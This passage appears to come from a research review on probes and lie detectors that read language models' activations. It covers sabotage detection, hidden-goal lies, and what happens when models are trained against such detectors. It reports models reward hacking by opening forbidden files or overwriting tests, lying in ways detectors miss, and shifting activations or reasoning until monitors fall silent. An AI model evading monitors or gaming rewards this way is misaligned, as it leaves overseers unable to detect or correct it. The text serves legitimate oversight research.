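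One test placed the models in SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary job for a user while secretly pursuing a harmful side task. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family, and most had AUROCs above 0.90 on the largest models. The best probe result was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On Kimi K3, the axial and covariance probes scored 0.98, while the linear ensemble scored 0.89. Wu and Wei had found almost no benefit from reading more layers and tokens in their largest models, but those models had at most 72 billion parameters and the task was much simpler.

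These agents' system prompts contained instructions to carry out the side task, so their misbehavior was prompted. The lie in a second test was also prompted, but it concerned the model's own reasoning. The researchers chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, gave it a hint that changed its answer, and asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The axial probe was close to perfect from Qwen3.5-9B upward. Detection was weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token.

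The third test is closer to trained-in lying. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, even though researchers haven't planted a goal in them. With contrast scoring, all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model with 9 billion or more parameters, compared with 0.61 to 0.80 on the model with 2 billion. Self-report did worse on the Qwen models, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96.

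But this test was easier than a real audit. The researchers kept only answers that another model rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, discarding between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. The remaining truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 different questions. A probe could therefore gain some of its accuracy by detecting a question's subject rather than deception, although contrast scoring should reduce that effect.

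### What could explain the disagreement

The median AUROCs were 0.75 in the UK study and 0.91 in the FAR.AI study. The most striking figures from the two studies, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and an AUROC of 0.997, exaggerate the difference because the first is a median and the second comes from the best of eight organisms.

At a fixed threshold, the results are closer still. If a probe catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers, its balanced accuracy is

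(0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69

This is only slightly better than the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The comparison also somewhat favors FAR.AI, which set each threshold using the organism's own honest answers, while the UK team used ordinary chat. The FAR.AI probes rank the lies considerably better, but neither study shows a detector that would reliably catch most of them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also made a closer comparison on the seven types of organism that both teams studied. Like the UK team, they used honest answers to control questions. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94, which was 0.19 above the Did-You-Lie probe's. It did better on the gender secrets and the four miscellaneous behaviors, but slightly worse on the maths organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning in place when they applied the probe to the denials. The reasoning behind the lies mentioned the hidden goal,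 so part of the advantage may come from that text.

Probe capacity explains some of the gap. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers they read, so the axial probe's design accounts for between about half and all of the 0.19 difference. But capacity made almost no difference in the main test of the organisms, where the linear ensemble, which averages several layers and uses contrast scoring, had a median of 0.90 and the axial probe had a median of 0.91.

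**Contrast scoring** may help because the follow-up question makes the model work out whether it told the truth. Self-report supports this explanation, since it uses a similar question and does equally well. If the explanation is right, contrast scoring may fail on a model that also lies when asked a general question about its truthfulness. Training taught the organisms to deny particular behaviors, but perhaps not to do this. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B could identify its own prompted lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when they just asked it, so a probe doesn't have to do much to score highly on this kind of question.

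**Training data**, together with every other difference the researchers didn't separate, could account for up to about 0.11 of the gap in the closer comparison. The Did-You-Lie probe learned only from lies about cities, whereas FIBS covers many situations. In SHADE-Arena, probes kept improving as the training data grew, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts. The amount of data seems to have mattered more than its variety. With 15,000 transcripts or more, changing the number of sources altered the average AUROC by at most 0.015. Hopkins and colleagues also found that more varied data didn't help their fine-tuned detectors, which learned from only about 5,000 examples at a time. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on models with hidden goals, so it's unclear whether more data would help there.

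**The choice of organisms** also favors the FAR.AI study. The UK results combine organisms built on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, while FAR.AI used only the Qwen 3.6 versions, in which the gender belief carried over better to new situations. FAR.AI also trained the Bird Labs organism itself, using a different method: it trained the organism to match the output probabilities of a model that had the goal in its prompt. Without that organism, the axial probe's best AUROC in the main test drops from 0.997 to 0.94.

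The two studies are therefore compatible. Lies instilled by training leave a signal in these models, and the UK team's probes missed part of it. The signal is strong enough to be useful in an audit alongside other evidence, which meets the weaker of the two hopes but falls well short of the stronger one.

### Lies that nobody planned

In both studies, every model organism's hidden goal began as a paragraph in a system prompt, and fine-tuning then trained it into the weights. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting lies probably still resemble prompted ones. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training because deception earned rewards might represent its lies quite differently.

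The political falsehoods are a partial exception because no safety researcher planted them, but they concern public facts rather than the model's own aims. EleutherAI noticed a similar limitation in its lie-detection contest, where even the lies instilled by training were often about facts that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals.

Both teams also kept only the hidden-goal lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the goal. In its main test, FAR.AI hid this reasoning from its probes, but the model had still written out the goal before it answered. The results therefore don't show whether probes would work on a model that never put its goal into words.

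Neither team reduced an organism's reward when a probe caught it, so training did not favor weakening or moving the signal. Cooney and colleagues consider it an important next step to train organisms against detectors. They also say a capable model might recognize a test of lie detectors and deliberately tell lies that are easy to detect, while saving subtler ones for real use.

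## What happens when models are trained against a probe

In the studies so far, nothing in a model's training depended on what the probe detected, so any loss of probe accuracy was a side effect. If a developer makes a lower probe score part of the training goal, training will favor any change that lowers the score, whether or not it improves the model's behavior. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

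In the earlier two-dimensional example, a model can lower the probe's score without changing its behavior. Honest replies are at (0, 0), bad ones are at (2, 0), and the probe's score is the first coordinate minus 1. If the model stops writing bad replies, every score is −1. But it can also keep writing them and subtract 2 from the first coordinate of all its activations, which moves bad replies to (0, 0) and honest ones to (−2, 0). The probe then flags neither, although the two kinds of reply are as far apart as before.

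Making a model larger or fine-tuning it for a new task might accidentally change its internal signals so that a probe no longer detects misbehavior, but training against the probe rewards such a change. Since 2024, several studies have found that models can misbehave while an activation monitor detects nothing unusual. Other researchers have studied when training on an internal signal improves a model's behavior, and whether the signal is still readable afterward.

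### Frozen and updated probes

In September 2026, researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tried to align models using only probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes their experiments on harmful answers and dishonesty. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, which never had safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal direction the researchers had removed. Both models readily answer harmful requests. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

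The researchers first trained a probe on labeled text, which for harmfulness meant 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each training step, the model then answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored every token of the answers. A positive score z indicates harm, and each token adds a loss of

max(0, 1 + z)

A token that scores +0.5 costs 1.5, one that scores −0.4 costs 0.6, and a token at −1 or below costs nothing. Averaging over the tokens gives the probe loss, and the full objective is

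probe loss + β · drift

The drift term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary, harmless exchanges have moved from the original model's. The constant β, which was 16 for Mistral and Qwen and 4 for Llama, sets how heavily the objective penalizes that drift. The objective does not specify what a good answer is.

The researchers mainly compared a frozen probe, which they never changed, with a continuously updated probe. To update the probe, they ran the same labeled answers through the model after every step and trained the probe further on the new activations.

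Training against frozen probes reduced the probe loss to zero but did not improve the models' behavior. Harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every model and type of probe. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved in the same direction, as in the two-dimensional example, until both were on the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

With continuously updated probes, harmfulness fell much further, and the models kept at least 95% of their performance on general benchmarks. The updates rotated the probe's direction by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed. Honesty also rose on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes.

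Updating the probe probably helps because shifting all the activations together lowers the model's loss only briefly. The next version of the probe moves its boundary along with the activations, and the loss rises again. To keep the loss low, the model has to write answers whose activations resemble those of the harmless examples.

Some of the harmless answers were poor. The trained Llama model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, described as a "bomb dish". Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts, and many responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. Answers were better in the honesty results, where the model stayed coherent and challenged false premises.

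### What a fresh probe can show

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to each model. For harmfulness, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For honesty, the AUROCs were 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original models. The researchers conclude that developers can train against a probe and still audit the model later.

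However, fresh probes did just as well on the models trained against frozen probes, even though those models still gave harmful answers. With a single linear probe, the AUROC was 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama. Because a fresh probe can detect the property about equally well whether the training worked or failed, its success is no evidence that the behavior improved.

These probes were also tested on labeled text that the trained model had not written. A high AUROC on such text means the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, which it can do without intending any harm. For example, in one answer that turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". On MASK, where the honesty gains appeared, a probe trained on instructed lies did not separate lies well even on the original model (AUROC 0.73), and it did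 only slightly worse after training (0.69 to 0.72).

If a model conceals an aim, researchers would again lack the labeled examples they need to refit a probe. The result makes it more plausible that information about the aim would remain in the activations after training against a probe, but it doesn't give researchers a way to find that information.

A probe fitted before training can fail even when a newly fitted one still works. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire repeated the harmfulness experiment. Within 50 training updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. Updating the training probe improved the model's behavior but did not prevent this drop. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless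 ones, while refit probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87.

### Using the score as a reward or as a direct penalty

A probe's score can enter training in two ways, and some elementary calculus shows the difference. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes reply y, and s(y) the score the probe gives that reply. The expected score is the sum of p(y)·s(y) over all replies. A small change in the model's weights changes it by approximately

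Σ s(y)·Δp(y) + Σ p(y)·Δs(y)

The first sum comes from the model writing different replies. The second comes from the same replies getting different scores, because the activations behind them have changed.

Suppose a model writes bad replies 40% of the time. Bad replies score +1 on the probe and good ones score −1, so the average score is −0.2. The model can lower this to −1 by writing only good replies, but it can also do so by shifting every score down by 0.8 while still writing bad replies 40% of the time.

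If developers use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, training follows only the first sum. It makes low-scoring replies more likely and treats each score as a fixed number. A direct penalty sends the training signal back through the probe into the model's activations, so it also follows the second sum. The Zurich and Tübingen experiments used a direct penalty.

Fel and colleagues compared the two on the same harmfulness task. For the reward, they used the average difference between harmful and safe answers, measured on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy's activations for a given text can't change, so the second sum is exactly zero. The table shows the best version of each model that kept 95% of its general performance and answered at least 80% of safe prompts that sound alarming.

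| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, direct penalty | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, direct penalty | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The reward reduced harmfulness further and barely affected the original probe's performance, but the models refused more harmless requests. The two methods also used different kinds of direction, so the researchers tested the same probe as a reward. Its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, which suggests that passing the training signal through the probe caused the damage. These results come from one training run per setting.

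Using a reward doesn't remove the Goodhart problem. With much longer training, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harm but were useless. But people can see this failure in the text.

Fel and colleagues found a similar contrast for cheating. They gave Qwen3.5-9B an arithmetic game in which it had to reach a target number, which was stored in a file it had been told not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model opened the file in about 15% of attempts at first and in 100% within ten updates. Subtracting an internal cheating score from the reward nearly eliminated the cheating, and the model solved 96 to 98% of the games honestly. Training with a direct route through the probe suppressed cheating just as well, but it lowered the original probe's balanced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.57, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 without that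 route.

However, the game made it unusually easy to earn the reward honestly. The prompt gave a range of numbers, and the target was always the lowest, so a model that noticed this could earn the full reward without opening the file. Cheating is harder to discourage when honest attempts often fail.

### When the alarm goes silent

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (November 2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a harder task. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems whose test system a model could trick into reporting success. They prepared their monitors before this training, when the model hardly ever cheated, using honest and cheating solutions written by another model. Their main monitor is a small network that summarizes the activations up to each token in a few numbers, one of which gives the cheating score. They compared it with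 a linear probe and a simple average difference.

In the reward version, each token the monitor flagged lost 4 points, and a response with at least 20 strongly flagged tokens lost the 4-point bonus for passing the tests. The penalty version added the scores of flagged tokens directly to the training loss. Both versions kept the monitors frozen.

When the main monitor or the linear probe was used as a reward, cheating stayed near zero in all three training runs, even after 720 steps. These models also solved more new problems honestly than an unguided model. Direct penalties were less reliable. The main monitor's penalty suppressed cheating for roughly the first 300 steps but eventually failed in all three runs. The penalty from a variant of that monitor kept cheating rare in two runs but failed in the third.

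The researchers then replayed 278 recorded cheating responses through the trained models. After reward training, the frozen monitors still flagged nearly all of them. After penalty training, they flagged none in any of the 12 runs, even where the model had stopped cheating. The monitors would therefore have given no warning if such a model had started cheating again.

The signal may have survived penalty training. The main monitor still ranked cheating tokens above other tokens with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993, so the scores had changed mostly in level, not order. Shire and Kim found the same kind of failure after ordinary updates, and a new threshold fixed some of those cases. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest recalibrating the monitors during training but have not tested this. Their replays show only how the monitors respond to supplied text, not to text the trained models would write themselves.

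### Evidence that rewards can move the signal too

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) casts some doubt on the contrast between rewards and direct penalties. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on difficult programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests, and repeated each experiment ten times. The model lost reward when a probe flagged a response, and no gradients passed through the probe, but the model was still cheating at the end of most runs.

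To see whether the activations had changed, the researchers gave the same responses to the trained model and the original and compared their probe scores. On the probe's scale from 0 to 1, the trained model scored 0.24 lower on average, meaning its activations looked less like cheating even though the text was identical. So a reward alone was enough to change the signal, which contradicts the simplest reading of the other two studies.

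The formula with two sums allows for this. Rewarding low-scoring replies changes the same weights that produce the activations, so the scores of fixed replies can also change, even though the reward does not target them directly. Applying the probes to a frozen copy of the model would prevent this, but Wong and colleagues applied theirs to the model in training, which they consider more realistic for large training runs.

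Another possible explanation is that their model had more to gain from cheating. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's reward suppressed cheating early, leaving little to penalize. But this doesn't fit the result Wong and colleagues got when they also trained a probe on cheating responses from three earlier runs. That probe suppressed cheating in new runs, yet the scores for fixed text still fell by 0.32 on average. A model can therefore behave well while its monitor becomes less sensitive.

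Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also tended to move the activations further. In the most extreme setting, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. The researchers also tried dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. The activations didn't move, but some runs still learned to cheat because the probe missed part of the cheating.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it would be. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were correct except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random errors.

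The rewards show why a fallible monitor can be enough. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points and the penalty is 3, so with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating is worth

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for code that runs and 3 more if it passes the tests. If the model solves a share q of the problems and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, honesty is worth

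0.5 + 3q − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3q

At the 35% solve rate typical when cheating rose sharply, this is 1.25, so honesty yields more reward. By the same arithmetic, honesty and cheating yield equal reward at a solve rate of 20%, which is about where the model started. This fits another of the paper's findings: without any monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set.

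### Using a detector to guide the labels

Developers can also keep the detector further from the model. Many assistants learn from human preferences, and people sometimes prefer a convincing lie to a disappointing truth. Experts could check every response, but that would cost too much. Cundy and Gleave studied a compromise called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD:

1. Experts label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive, and developers train a lie detector on the model's activations for them.
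2. The detector scores the responses in a much larger dataset.
3. Experts review the responses it flags, and cheaper labelers judge the rest.
4. The resulting preferences train the model in the usual way.

The detector is used only for labeling. But the model still has an incentive to lie, because a lie that the detector misses still goes to labelers, who may prefer it.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labelers, giving an undetected lie a value of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a labeler chooses a lie of value v over the truth is

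eᵛ / (eᵛ + e)

This comes to about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. The dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant either admits or denies having recommended unsuitable content to children. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with a linear probe trained on 5% of the data.

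How often the trained models lied depended largely on the share of lies the detector caught. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from FAR.AI, reports that models trained with reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their responses when the detector caught 60 to 70% of lies, and in less than 25% when it caught more than 80%. FAR.AI attributes the difference to a sensitive detector leaving too few undetected lies in the data for a model to learn what they have in common.

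The first of those results shows that the models were not just lying and hoping for the best. If a detector catches a share t of lies at random, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the value of telling the truth whenever t is more than a third. When t is 60 to 70%, a model that lied at random would have done better by being honest. The trained models lied anyway because they had learned which lies the detector missed, and their lies almost never triggered it.

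The training method also affected how often models lied. Models that learned directly from the fixed pairs of answers, without generating their own, lied about half as often on average. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original, fairly honest model also reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising this penalty cut the share of deceptive responses from as much as 95% to 25%.

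In these experiments, the detector reads the original model's activations for each response, so the trained model can't fool it by changing its own activations. The models escaped detection by telling different lies. SOLiD's failures therefore come mainly from gaps in which lies the detector covers, and they provide little evidence about whether its signal survives in the trained model.

### Detector-guided labels in larger models

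Probes usually improve with model size, but so does a model's ability to learn what its labelers overlook, so it was unclear whether SOLiD would work better or worse with larger models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth et al.) tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, adjusting the drift penalty so that all of them moved about equally far from their starting points. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

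The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high for such a sensitive detector. If the detector had still caught 99% of the trained model's lies, at most 1% of responses could have been undetected lies, even if the model always lied. So the largest model's lies must also have been mostly the kind the detector misses. Some of the 14% may be labeling errors, because a language model decided which responses were deceptive, and in the original study such a judge agreed with people only 91% of the time.

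SOLiD also depends heavily on where the detector's training data come from. Hollinsworth and colleagues set detectors to catch 90% of lies and counted how many honest responses they flagged. A detector trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7 to 14% for Llama and 43 to 67% for Qwen. In another test, a detector trained on text from other models and set to high sensitivity flagged more than half of the truthful responses from the model in training.

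With this many false alarms, SOLiD would send so many honest responses to the experts that it would save little money. A cheaper variant, which rejects flagged responses without review, worked about as well as the full method when false alarms were rare. With a mismatched detector, though, this variant would teach the model to avoid honest answers.

All the lies in these experiments contradict something in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could also catch them. If a model lied about its hidden aims, experts might not know whether to label the statement a lie, even after the detector flagged it.

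### A penalty on written reasoning

The same problem arises when developers check a model's written reasoning, rather than its activations, for signs of misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a model when a monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. Wong and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that such penalties can make the reasoning less revealing without suppressing the cheating.

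As with the frozen probes, the evidence of misbehavior declined more than the misbehavior did. That evidence may be harder to recover here, though. Developers can often refit a probe that no longer detects a signal, but if the model never wrote down its reasoning, they would have to look for it elsewhere, for instance in the activations.

### Whether to train on these signals at all

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in a March 2025 essay, *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that developers should never train a model against the tools they use to inspect it. The model may learn to defeat the tools without behaving any better, and the developers then can't easily tell whether an apparent improvement is real. On this view, a modest gain in behavior isn't worth the risk.

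The Zurich and Tübingen study argues against such a categorical rule, because updated probes improved behavior and fresh probes could still read the property. It agrees with Neel Nanda, a coauthor of the experiments with Qwen3-4B, who argued in February 2026 that training on model internals deserves research. According to Fel and colleagues, signals escape probes in predictable ways that researchers can study and learn to detect. They add that a ban would still leave indirect pressure against the monitor, because developers who see a model cheating will adjust its rewards until the alarms stop.

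Fel and colleagues propose testing for a lost signal in five stages: the original probe, a refit linear probe, a nonlinear probe, other layers, and finally a separate model that reads the text. In their language-model experiments, refitting a linear probe was usually enough to recover the signal.

Frequent updating may have a risk of its own, based on their experiments with simplified models. They trained a small network while repeatedly erasing the direction that carried an unwanted feature. When they updated the erased direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt the feature along a new direction, and a linear probe could read it easily. When they updated it at intervals of 10 steps or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network still used the feature, and a nonlinear probe could read it almost perfectly.

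A feature can disappear from linear probes in this way if the network combines it with another feature. Suppose the unwanted feature x and a harmless feature c are each +1 or −1, and the activations contain c and the product c·x. When x is +1, the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and when x is −1, they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. But multiplying the two numbers gives x exactly, and a later layer can approximate this multiplication.

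So far this is mainly a warning, because erasing a direction is a harsher intervention than adding a probe's score to the loss, and nonlinear probes improved on linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC in the harmfulness experiments. Still, a developer who often updates a linear probe should also check with a nonlinear one.

One compromise is to train against one detector and keep another in reserve. Wong and colleagues have some evidence on how well this works, though it comes from language models that judged responses rather than from probes. Training against one judge reduced its accuracy by 43% and that of three judges not used in training by 30 to 34%. The researchers think weak judges or poor prompts may be partly responsible, but training can evidently reduce a detector's accuracy even when it doesn't use that detector.
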